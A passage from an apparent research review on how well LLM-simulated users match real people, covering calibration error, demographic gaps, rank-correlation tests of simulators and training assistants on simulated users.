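calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |success with people in group *i* − success with simulated users in group *i*|

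Here *wᵢ* is the share of the data in group *i*. The absolute value stops an overestimate in one group from cancelling an underestimate in another, so calibration error is never smaller than the gap between the overall rates. A simulator that raises success from 63.6% to 77.8% has an error of at least about 14 points.

Chance errors don't cancel out, so even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error above zero. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, comparing groups of participants with each other gave an error of 8.1 points. Although GPT-4o behaved oddly, its error was only slightly higher, at 9.6 points.

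Seshadri and colleagues used the measure on 18 of the shop tasks. To choose them, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks by how many times the agent succeeded, from zero to five. They picked three tasks from each of the six levels. Each participant then did four tasks with the same agent. They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups defined by country, dialect and age, except for one group of 22.

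The success rate on these tasks was 50.0% with simulated users, by construction, and 50.6% with American participants who spoke Standard American English. Although these rates were almost the same, the calibration error for those participants was 11.7 points. For all the American participants together, the success rate was 45.2% and the calibration error was 15.1 points.

### Regression to the mean

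For the American participants, the gaps between simulated users and people were largest at two levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate tasks look easier.

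The result for the hardest tasks is partly a statistical artefact, because the same five runs determined both the difficulty level and the simulated success rate. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 15%, it has a 44% chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks were in the 0% group by chance. A fresh set of runs with the same simulator would raise that group's success rate and lower the rate at the other end, through regression to the mean.

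A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose people behave exactly like the simulated users, and the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After *k* successes in five runs, the expected true rate is (*k* + 1)/7:

| Simulated successes | Simulated success rate | Expected rate on new runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 14 |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 29% | 9 |
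| 2 of 5 | 40% | 43% | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% | 14 |

A perfect simulator would therefore have had a calibration error of nearly nine points. That figure falls to about five if we assume that more of the tasks have true rates close to 0% or 100%, as in a beta distribution with both parameters at one half. Regression to the mean could thus account for between a third and a little over half of the 15.1 points.

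It explains up to about half of the gap on the hardest tasks but very little on moderate ones, where new runs should have given about 57%, compared with 39% for people. That overestimate looks real, although it is based on three tasks.

The difficulty levels were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the tasks with simulated users told to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level. They took this as a sign of how sensitive difficulty is to the prompt, but chance alone would have moved 10 or 11 tasks on either assumption about the spread. A second set of simulated runs, used only to measure success, would have avoided the problem. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided it by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all 31 simulators.

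### Dialect, age and country

Regression to the mean can't explain differences between groups of people, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated runs.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
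| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent did much worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%), but the smaller of those two groups had only 22 people. The agent also took the right action with the wrong details more often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%).

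The higher calibration error for these speakers mostly follows from their lower success rate. Simulated success was 50.0%, so a group with a success rate of 39.4% must have an error of roughly 10.6 points or more. This is still a serious problem in practice, because a company that tested its agent only on simulated users would overestimate how well it served these speakers, while having a fair idea of how well it served the other group.

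The study can't show that dialect was the cause. It kept only white participants who described their everyday English as standard and Black participants who described theirs as African American Vernacular English, so race and dialect always went together. Participants' descriptions of their everyday English also don't establish how they typed to a shop's chatbot.

The differences between countries are weaker evidence. The success rates did not differ significantly, and each country's group supplied only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance alone could easily shift the result at a given level by eight or ten points.

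### Prompting a simulator to be more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less polite and less helpful by changing their prompt. In a test on 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes.

| | People | Usual prompt | Realistic prompt |
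|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and gave information later, as intended. But it expressed too much uncertainty, became less emotional despite the instruction, and predicted the agent's success rate less accurately. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might exist.

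Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with lighter changes. Asking the simulated user to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, while the Kenyan equivalent raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan participants. New runs and redrawn difficulty levels could produce differences in error this large.

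*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automated the search for a prompt. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates customer personalities, and kept the versions whose conversations most resembled those Zhou and colleagues had collected from people. With DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the customer, the average of the four behaviour scores rose from 57 to 75, compared with 93 for people. In a blind test, judges took 80.4% of the resulting customers for human, about the same as for real people (80.0%) and more than for the usual simulator (46.5%).

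The search selected for the same features that the behaviour scores count, so we would expect those scores to rise. The blind test is better evidence that the messages look human. Neither measures whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as it would with people. In a later comparison in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), these personalities raised the User-Sim Index only from 67.5 to 69.4 on airline tasks and lowered it from 72.0 to 62.1 on shop tasks.

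### Would a simulated user rely on the answer?

The comparisons so far concern conversations with a task to finish. Researchers also want to know when people trust an AI's answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) checked whether simulated users could have replaced the participants in such a study.

The original was Rel-A.I., a 2025 study led by Kaitlyn Zhou. Fifty people read questions in five subjects, from college mathematics to law, along with the opening words of an AI agent's answer. They had to decide whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. The opening words varied in confidence, as in "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to several open models. The table gives the share of decisions to rely on the agent, averaged over the five subjects:

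| Agent's wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% | 0% | 77% |

Mistral Small's reliance on the agent came closest to people's, but differed from it by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 combinations of subject and wording. Changing the wording from unsure to certain raised people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by 32. One very small model never relied on the agent.

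People relied on the agent somewhat more for mathematics than for law, and Wang and Hu also tested whether the models reproduced such differences between subjects. Mistral Small's error on these differences averaged 8.3 points. They estimate that repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of 3.5 points and that assuming no difference between subjects would give 4.6, so a researcher would have done better on this question without the simulation.

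Describing different kinds of people in the prompt brought Phi 3.5 mini's overall rates closer to people's, cutting the error from 37.8 points to 20.0. But it also raised the model's error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

The models were small or mid-sized and none was a leading commercial model, so the result is weak evidence about what the best simulators could do. Wang and Hu also lacked the original participants' individual choices and had to guess which wording had gone with which question. The models' errors are still informative. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 combinations in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 31 points on average.

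### Newer simulators and the same human data

Most of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026 a group at Meta repeated much of the comparison with newer ones. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, left out the ratings, so their version of the index has five parts. The DeepSeek-V3.1 row recalculates its earlier result in the same way:

| Simulator | Five-part index | Calibration error (points) |
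|---|---|---|
| People, compared with each other | 91.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (earlier study) | 76.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.3 | 20.8 |
| Osim-8B, trained to simulate people | 80.4 | 13.5 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 80.2 | 6.9 |

The newer general models are no more like people than the best of the older models, and their calibration errors look much worse. The agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations with the newer models, compared with 63.6% with people. Phan and colleagues conclude that these models make tasks substantially easier.

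The size of that gap is hard to trust, because the agent had changed too. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the agent, but the 63.6% they give as its success rate with people is the figure Zhou and colleagues measured with the older GPT-5.2. A better agent would succeed more often with any customer. The calibration errors fit this explanation. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 they equal the gap in overall success, which happens only when simulated success is at least as high as human success at every level of difficulty. Easier customers would produce the same pattern, so we can't separate the two causes with these data. If GPT-5.5 would do better than 63.6% with people, then MIMESIS-9B, which seems almost perfectly calibrated, is a harder customer than people are.

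Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, avoided this problem by keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent and reusing 483 of the human conversations. They compared several ways of steering newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and found that the methods whose messages looked most human were not reliably the ones that reproduced the agent's successes and failures. They were promoting their own method, but the finding agrees with earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote unlike people but was well calibrated.

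Zhou and colleagues also tested five of their simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators kept roughly the same order on the index. However, the human conversations used for comparison were still with GPT-5.2, so the test doesn't show how people would have behaved with Gemini. People adapt to the agent they are talking to, and one that asks better questions may get fuller answers.

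New human data could also be less artificial. In both studies, participants saw the whole task from the start and had nothing at stake. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* describes a live study in which 36 people held 239 chats while the interface gradually revealed the facts of the task and offered optional suggestions for what to do next. Revealing the facts gradually discourages people from pasting in everything at once, but the suggestions come from a language model, so they may bring back some of the model-like behaviour that using human participants was meant to avoid.

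## Testing whether a simulator ranks systems as people do

A developer choosing which of three assistants to release needs to know how they rank more than their exact success rates. Zhou and colleagues consider simulators valuable for broad comparisons of this kind, though they want claims about real users checked with people. Their data can't show whether such comparisons are reliable, because all 451 participants talked to the same agent. Testing whether a simulator ranks systems as people do requires people's judgments of several systems. This is separate from testing realism, because a simulator that writes nothing like a customer can still rank systems correctly, and a realistic one can get the order wrong.

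### Rank correlations

Two measures of agreement between rankings are in common use. One is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The other, Spearman's ρ, uses the distance *d* between a system's places in the two rankings. With *n* systems and no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the simulator swaps the best two, five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Two systems have each moved one place, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Both scores are fairly high, even though a developer relying on the simulator would release B when people prefer A.

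Swapping the worst two systems gives the same scores as swapping the best two, but does no harm. In 2008 Emine Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a version of τ that scores the two cases differently. For each system below the top of the simulator's list, it takes the share of the systems above it that people also rank higher. It then averages these shares and rescales the average to run from −1 to 1.

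| Simulator's order | τ | ρ | Top-weighted τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The number of systems also affects how τ should be interpreted. With four systems, a random ordering has a 17% chance of reaching a τ of 0.67 or more. Swapping the best two systems lowers τ to 0.67 when there are four systems but only to 0.94 when there are nine, although the simulator picks the wrong best system in both cases.

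None of these measures reflects how far apart the systems are. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) raises this objection to validating simulators by comparing systems in pairs.

### SimulatorArena

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind with human ratings of conversations. They paid 107 crowd workers to talk to nine assistants, from the small Phi-3 models to GPT-4o, and collected 909 conversations for about $10,000. In about half, the worker chose a competition mathematics problem and the assistant tutored them through it. In the rest, the assistant helped them write an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes, and the worker then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

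The researchers then had GPT-4o play each worker, with the same assistant and the same problem or topic, and rate the resulting conversation. The plain simulator was given only the task and reasoned briefly before each message. Its messages in tutoring averaged 90 words, compared with 16 for people.

Other versions also received a user profile describing what the person knew or wanted and how they wrote and behaved. The profile covered more than 25 traits, such as message length, grammar mistakes and how often the person asked for clarification. With the profile, the correlation (ρ) with people's ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, less than 3% of the price of a human one.

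Those correlations are neither for single conversations nor for the nine assistants. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels, or with each of three types of document. They also reported the other two levels:

| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, plain | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
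| Tutoring, with profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, plain | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, with profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues prefer the 27 groups because averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings while leaving more than nine data points. But the groups differ in problem difficulty as well as in assistant. If harder problems lead to worse ratings whatever the assistant, a simulator that also gives them worse ratings will match people more closely, and this doesn't help anyone choose a tutor.

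The last column is the relevant one for that choice, and the tutoring profile made the result there slightly worse. The values of τ imply that the plain simulator ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of assistants as people did, while the simulator with a profile ordered 31 that way. Nine assistants are too few to show that the profile does harm, but the results also give no sign that it helps a developer pick a tutor.

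On writing tasks, the simulator with a profile got only 23 of the 36 pairs right. This doesn't count heavily against it, because people rated most of the assistants almost equally. Seven of the nine had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, with the small Llama 3.1 8B ahead of GPT-4o. If single ratings have a standard deviation of, say, 1.5 points, an average over 51 conversations has a standard error of about 0.2, so the order of those seven is largely due to chance and no simulator could be expected to reproduce it.

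The Pearson correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of ranks, is 0.93 for the same nine assistants. It is that high mostly because of the two Phi-3 models, which people rated well below the others. The simulator can evidently identify a bad writing assistant, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it can rank good ones.

### How much the profiles explain

The tutoring figure of 0.77 comes from the best of eight profile variants, one with only the traits describing how the person interacted. The full profile reached 0.65, not much above the plain simulator's 0.61. In writing, the full profile did best of the eight, at 0.70, but the plain simulator reached 0.71 when told how long its messages should be. Dou and colleagues found the gains from the best profiles statistically significant, but choosing the best variant on the same data used to evaluate it tends to overstate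 its performance.

The more serious problem is that the profiles already contain some of the human verdict they were supposed to help predict. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was about to imitate. The traits include how the person expressed frustration and, in tutoring, how well they understood each concept. If a poor tutor confused and annoyed someone, their profile therefore describes a confused and irritable person. When the simulator plays that person with the same tutor, the conversation will probably go badly again.

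A fairer test would take the profile from the same worker's conversation with a different assistant. The workers averaged more than eight conversations each, so the data may allow this. Dou and colleagues did remove the link between profile and assistant when they used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, because every assistant faced the same set of profiles. But they had no human ratings for that ranking. On writing tasks, 17 of the 18 assistants scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for the interaction, a range about as narrow as that of the group people had failed to separate.

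The case for profiles rests partly on how much people differ. Among 186 pairs of workers who used the same assistant on the same writing topic, 78.5% gave it different ratings, which is unsurprising on a ten-point scale, but 41.9% differed by more than one point. Dou and colleagues conclude that simulators should model users individually. The ratings may also have differed because some people rate more generously or because their conversations went differently, and a description of someone's writing style wouldn't capture either.

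This disagreement also makes the low correlations for single conversations hard to interpret. If one person's rating poorly predicts another's, 0.36 might be close to the highest any simulator could reach. The study does not report the correlation between two separate groups of people rating the same assistants, which would be a useful comparison.

The paper does report how well GPT-4o's ratings matched people's when it rated the human conversations instead of simulated ones. Over the 27 groups, the correlation was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the human's messages with simulated ones lowered the correlation only slightly in tutoring, to 0.77, so most of the remaining disagreement there came from how GPT-4o rated the conversations. In writing, the correlation fell further, to 0.70.

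*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used the same data to test only how well simulators rate an assistant. Its simulators read the human conversations and rated the assistant after each turn. Average ratings from specially trained simulators correlated better with people's verdicts than those from simulators that had only been prompted. This result doesn't show that the trained simulators would also hold the right conversations.

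### Pairs of systems with a known order

Human ratings of many systems are expensive, so researchers have looked for systems whose ranking they can know in advance. *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (Labhishetty and Zhai, 2021) proposed evaluating simulators with "testers", each a set of systems, usually two, with an expected ranking. With two systems, the simulator uses both on many search topics, and its success rate is the share of topics on which the system expected to be better scores higher.

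The expected order may come from earlier experiments or from the way the systems were built. Balog and Zhai describe testers for conversational recommenders that degrade a system on purpose, for example by giving one version less of the conversation or less training data.

*Models and Evaluation of User Simulation in Information Retrieval* (Labhishetty, 2023) tried six testers on 47 TREC topics and 50,000 documents. Each tester compared BM25, the standard search formula, with a variant. Four variants were expected to beat BM25 because they also used the searcher's earlier queries or clicks. The other two were expected to do worse because they lacked part of the formula, either the weight for how often a word occurs in a document or the weight for how rare it is in the collection.

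The test used four simulated searchers. The careful one typed two or three sensible words and clicked only on relevant documents. The error-prone one typed similar queries but sometimes clicked on irrelevant documents. The one-word searcher clicked like the error-prone one but typed a single word, and the random one typed and clicked at random.

| Expected winner | Careful | Error-prone | One-word | Random | Tester's reliability |
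|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier queries, setting 1 | 77% | 74% | 81% | 2% | 0.77 |
| Earlier queries, setting 2 | 72% | 72% | 87% | 2% | 0.77 |
| Earlier clicks, setting 1 | 79% | 72% | 64% | 2% | 0.71 |
| Earlier clicks, setting 2 | 81% | 64% | 57% | 0% | 0.67 |
| BM25 over version without word frequency | 34% | 38% | 36% | 0% | 0.36 |
| BM25 over version without word rarity | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
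| Simulator's reliability | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.01 | – |

The random searcher probably scores only 2% because a random word finds nothing relevant with either system, and a tie doesn't count as a success. The one-word searcher scores 0% because its searches also end in ties. When a query has only one word, the weight for that word's rarity multiplies every document's score by the same number, so both versions return the same list. A real person who types one word would see no difference either, so this tester penalises the simulator for a correct result.

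### How RATE estimates both reliabilities

These results raise an awkward question. When even the careful searcher fails a tester on two topics out of three, is the searcher at fault or the tester? Labhishetty and Zhai (2022), in *RATE*, short for reliability-aware tester-based evaluation, answer it by estimating both reliabilities together. They assume that a good simulator passes reliable testers and that a reliable tester is one that good simulators pass:

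*R*(simulator) = Σ success rate × *R*(tester) / Σ *R*(tester), summed over the testers

*R*(tester) = Σ success rate × *R*(simulator) / Σ *R*(simulator), summed over the simulators

Each reliability depends on the other, so the program starts from a guess and repeats the calculation:

1. Run every simulator on every tester and record the success rates.
2. Give every tester a reliability of 1. A simulator's reliability is then its plain average success rate: 0.66 for the careful searcher, 0.61 for the error-prone one, 0.54 for the one-word one and 0.01 for the random one.
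3. Work out each tester's reliability as an average weighted by those four numbers. The random searcher now counts for almost nothing. The two testers that remove part of BM25 fall to about 0.36 and 0.33, while the others stay between 0.68 and 0.77.
4. Recalculate the simulators' reliabilities with the testers' new weights. The one-word searcher gains most, because the tester it always fails now counts for less.
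5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing, which gives the reliabilities in the table.

The method needs no human data, but this is also its main weakness, because it can measure only consensus among simulators. If most of them share a mistake, such as overrating long documents, the testers that reward the mistake will look reliable and the simulators that make it will look good. For the two doubtful testers, for example, the calculation would give the same numbers whether BM25's weights don't help on these topics or the simulated searchers are unable to benefit from them.

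Labhishetty compared this formula with one in which a simulator is reliable when its success rates are close to the testers' reliabilities. With 50 copies of the random searcher in the pool, the alternative gave the random searcher a reliability of 0.98 and the three sensible simulators 0.22 to 0.31. The formula described above left all the simulators' reliabilities almost unchanged. Adding many simulators that fail everything therefore has little effect on it, but adding many that pass the wrong testers could still distort its results.

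Labhishetty suggests running some testers with real people and using the people's success rates as those testers' starting values. With this formula, starting values alone would not change the final estimates, because the calculation converges on the same answer from any positive start. To affect the estimates, the human figures would have to stay fixed while the program estimates the rest.

### Realism against ranking agreement

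SimulatorArena gives reason to doubt that a developer can test ranking agreement just by checking that simulated sessions look human. The tutoring simulator that an LLM judge found hardest to tell from a person had a profile of writing style and a limit on message length. The judge's accuracy was only 5 points from guessing, but the simulator's correlation with people's ratings over the 27 groups was 0.63. The simulator that reached 0.77 was easier to tell from a person, with the judge's accuracy 14.5 points from guessing.

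*SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how a simulator's realism relates to its ranking agreement in search. The study ran four click simulators on two sets of real search sessions, one from TREC and one from the web portal AOL. To measure realism, it trained a classifier to separate real sessions from simulated ones, among other checks. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it rates a random simulated session as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and a lower AUC means a more realistic simulator. To measure ranking agreement, the study compared each simulator's ranking of ten search systems with their ranking by nDCG.

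| Simulator | AUC, TREC | τ, TREC | AUC, AOL | τ, AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based click model | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Model that stops when satisfied | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Imitation of a language model's clicks | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Clicks by position only | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

Over 48 runs, the classifier's score had a correlation of only 0.09 with τ. The distance between real and simulated click depth (how far down the list the clicks fell) had a stronger correlation, 0.43, with larger distances going with worse agreement. This distance still accounts for only about 18% of the variation in τ.

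The position-only simulator produces plausible clicks but is useless for ranking systems. It clicks often on the first result and less often further down, as people do, regardless of what the results are. Every system therefore gets about the same clicks, and the simulator's ranking of them is noise. On the AOL sessions, it was about as easy for the classifier to detect as the position-based model (0.92 and 0.91), even though the position-based model ranked systems well.

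That counterexample is better evidence than the correlations. The 48 runs are four simulators on two datasets, each repeated with six random seeds, so there are only eight different cases. With eight cases, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant. The six cases in which the simulator takes relevance into account all have a τ of at least 0.78, so the analysis mostly tests which realism check identifies the one simulator that ignores relevance. The difference between 0.09 and 0.43 is weak evidence for preferring click depth as a check.

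The test also doesn't show that the "valid" simulators agree with people. Zerhoudi made the ten systems by mixing the true relevance labels with different amounts of random noise, so they differ only in how noisy they are. Real systems have different strengths, such as handling long queries well or finding official sites. Zerhoudi judged the simulators' rankings against nDCG, computed from the same labels the simulators used to determine which results were worth clicking. A simulator that clicks mostly on documents labelled relevant will almost inevitably rank a system higher if it puts more of them at the top. Zerhoudi acknowledges that nDCG is a proxy.

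### Simulators that favour one system

A simulator that inflates every assistant's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, just as evenly spread errors in a language model's relevance labels don't, but a simulator that favours some assistants over others does. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately built this favouritism into a simulator to test whether the usual checks would detect it.

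They replayed real sessions in which people and an agent had made things such as web apps and games. Each session was replayed twice, once with a normal simulated user and once with a sabotaged one. There were ten forms of sabotage. In one, the simulated user excused a chosen agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback. In others, it approved broken work, pursued the wrong goal or switched language. Another turned the original user's annoyance with the original agent into a permanent trait, which is also a risk with SimulatorArena's profiles.

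The checks adapted from SimulatorArena and from an earlier study of coding agents each detected six of the ten faults. Those adapted from *VISTA* detected five, and those behind the User-Sim Index detected none. All four sets of checks missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some overall scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set of checks, which detects all ten faults, though this is less impressive because they chose both the faults and the checks. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions is more informative. SimulatorArena's simulator agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, while one built on detailed profiles matched the real users most closely, both as a group and individually.

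Favouritism can also arise without sabotage if the simulator or the rater comes from the same family as one of the assistants. Dou and colleagues checked their rater, GPT-4o, for this. It gave its own tutoring the highest marks, but three of the other four models they tried as raters also rated GPT-4o's tutoring highest, as did the people. This check is possible only if the test includes an assistant related to the rater.

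### Choosing the systems and the human standard

A simulator's τ or ρ depends on which systems it ranked, and can be very different for another set. Breuer, Fuhr and Schaer (2023), in *Validating Synthetic Usage Data in Living Lab Environments*, found that simple click models could put distinct search methods in the right order after learning from only 20 logged sessions for each of 50 queries. Versions of a single method with different settings were harder to order. As with relevance labels from a language model, the test should therefore use systems as similar to each other as the ones the developer has to choose between, such as versions of one assistant.

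Close systems also need more human data, because people's own order becomes uncertain. The table assumes ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and different people for each assistant:

| True difference in average rating | Chance that 50 conversations per assistant give the right order | Conversations per assistant for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | over 99% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 49 |
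| 0.2 | 75% | about 300 |

Collecting 300 conversations with each assistant would cost about $2,000 per assistant at SimulatorArena's price for writing conversations. A developer who can't afford that can still split the human participants randomly into two halves and calculate the rank correlation between the halves' judgments of the assistants. If that correlation is only 0.5, a simulator that has a correlation of 0.5 with one half matches it as well as another group of people that size would.

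The human measure that a simulator is tested against can matter more than any of this. In SimulatorArena's tutoring conversations, Phi-3 medium had the second-lowest average rating of the nine assistants, at 5.67 out of 10. But 79% of the people it tutored submitted the right answer, the highest share, ahead of GPT-4o's 78%. Only 33 of its conversations remained after SimulatorArena removed those in which it gave away the solution at once, and it may have given too much away in some of the others. A simulator that reproduced the ratings perfectly would rank this tutor eighth, while one that reproduced the share of right answers would rank it first. Neither ranking shows which tutor taught people the most, because that would require testing people on new problems without the assistant.

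## Training an assistant on simulated users

A simulator's errors do more damage when developers use it to train an assistant than when they use it to rank finished ones, because the assistant learns from those errors.

### The training loop

Most studies use some version of this procedure:

1. The simulator makes a request and the assistant replies. They take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or reaches a limit.
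2. A judge scores the conversation. The judge is usually a language model, but it can be a fixed rule or the simulator itself.
3. The program repeats the same request several times, which gives a group of different conversations with different scores.
4. It adjusts the assistant so that replies from the better conversations become more likely and replies from the worse ones less likely.
5. It moves on to new requests and continues until the average score stops rising.

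For step 4, recent studies mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each conversation with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four conversations score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. In the basic version, every reply in a conversation gets the same advantage, so a good question and a clumsy apology in the same successful conversation get equal credit.

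Training an assistant on simulated users can go wrong in two ways. The simulator may write messages that real users would not, so the assistant practises on unrealistic conversations. For example, if a simulated customer always gives the order number in the first message, the assistant can't learn to ask for it, however good the judge that scores the conversations is. The reward may also be wrong. A judge that overrates long answers will teach the assistant to write long answers, even if real people write all the user messages.

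### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated the first kind of error. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, varying only the simulator and keeping the same judges, scoring instructions and training method. The judges were two language models that scored each conversation from 0 to 10. They had access to the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer.

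All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was prompted with only a role and a goal. A second prompted simulator opened with a real user's first message, and a third was given a random personality trait, such as impatience. The fourth was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations used to train UserLM-8b.

Then 283 people used the assistants to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

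| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned simulator, against trained on plain prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant on the plain prompted simulator therefore did not detectably help people, while training it on the fine-tuned simulator helped them modestly but clearly. Participants often described the replies of the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and better connected to the conversation, though sometimes too long. They found the assistant trained on the prompted simulator thorough but stiff.

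This comparison doesn't isolate fine-tuning completely. Conversations with the fine-tuned simulator also started from real opening messages, and those with the plain prompted one did not. Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations from the same source as WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply, and language models that had not been judges in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. These results show how much the opening message might matter:

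| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Prompted, plain | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with personality traits | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Starting from real messages accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 points by which the fine-tuned simulator beats the plain one. Fine-tuning helps further, since the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with real openings in 60.0% of comparisons. People preferred it to the assistant trained on the plain simulator 57.3% of the time, but that result probably reflects both the real openings and the fine-tuning. People did not try the assistants trained on the two better prompted simulators.

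Adding personality traits made little difference. The assistant trained with the traits beat the one trained with real openings in 51.0% of WildBench comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

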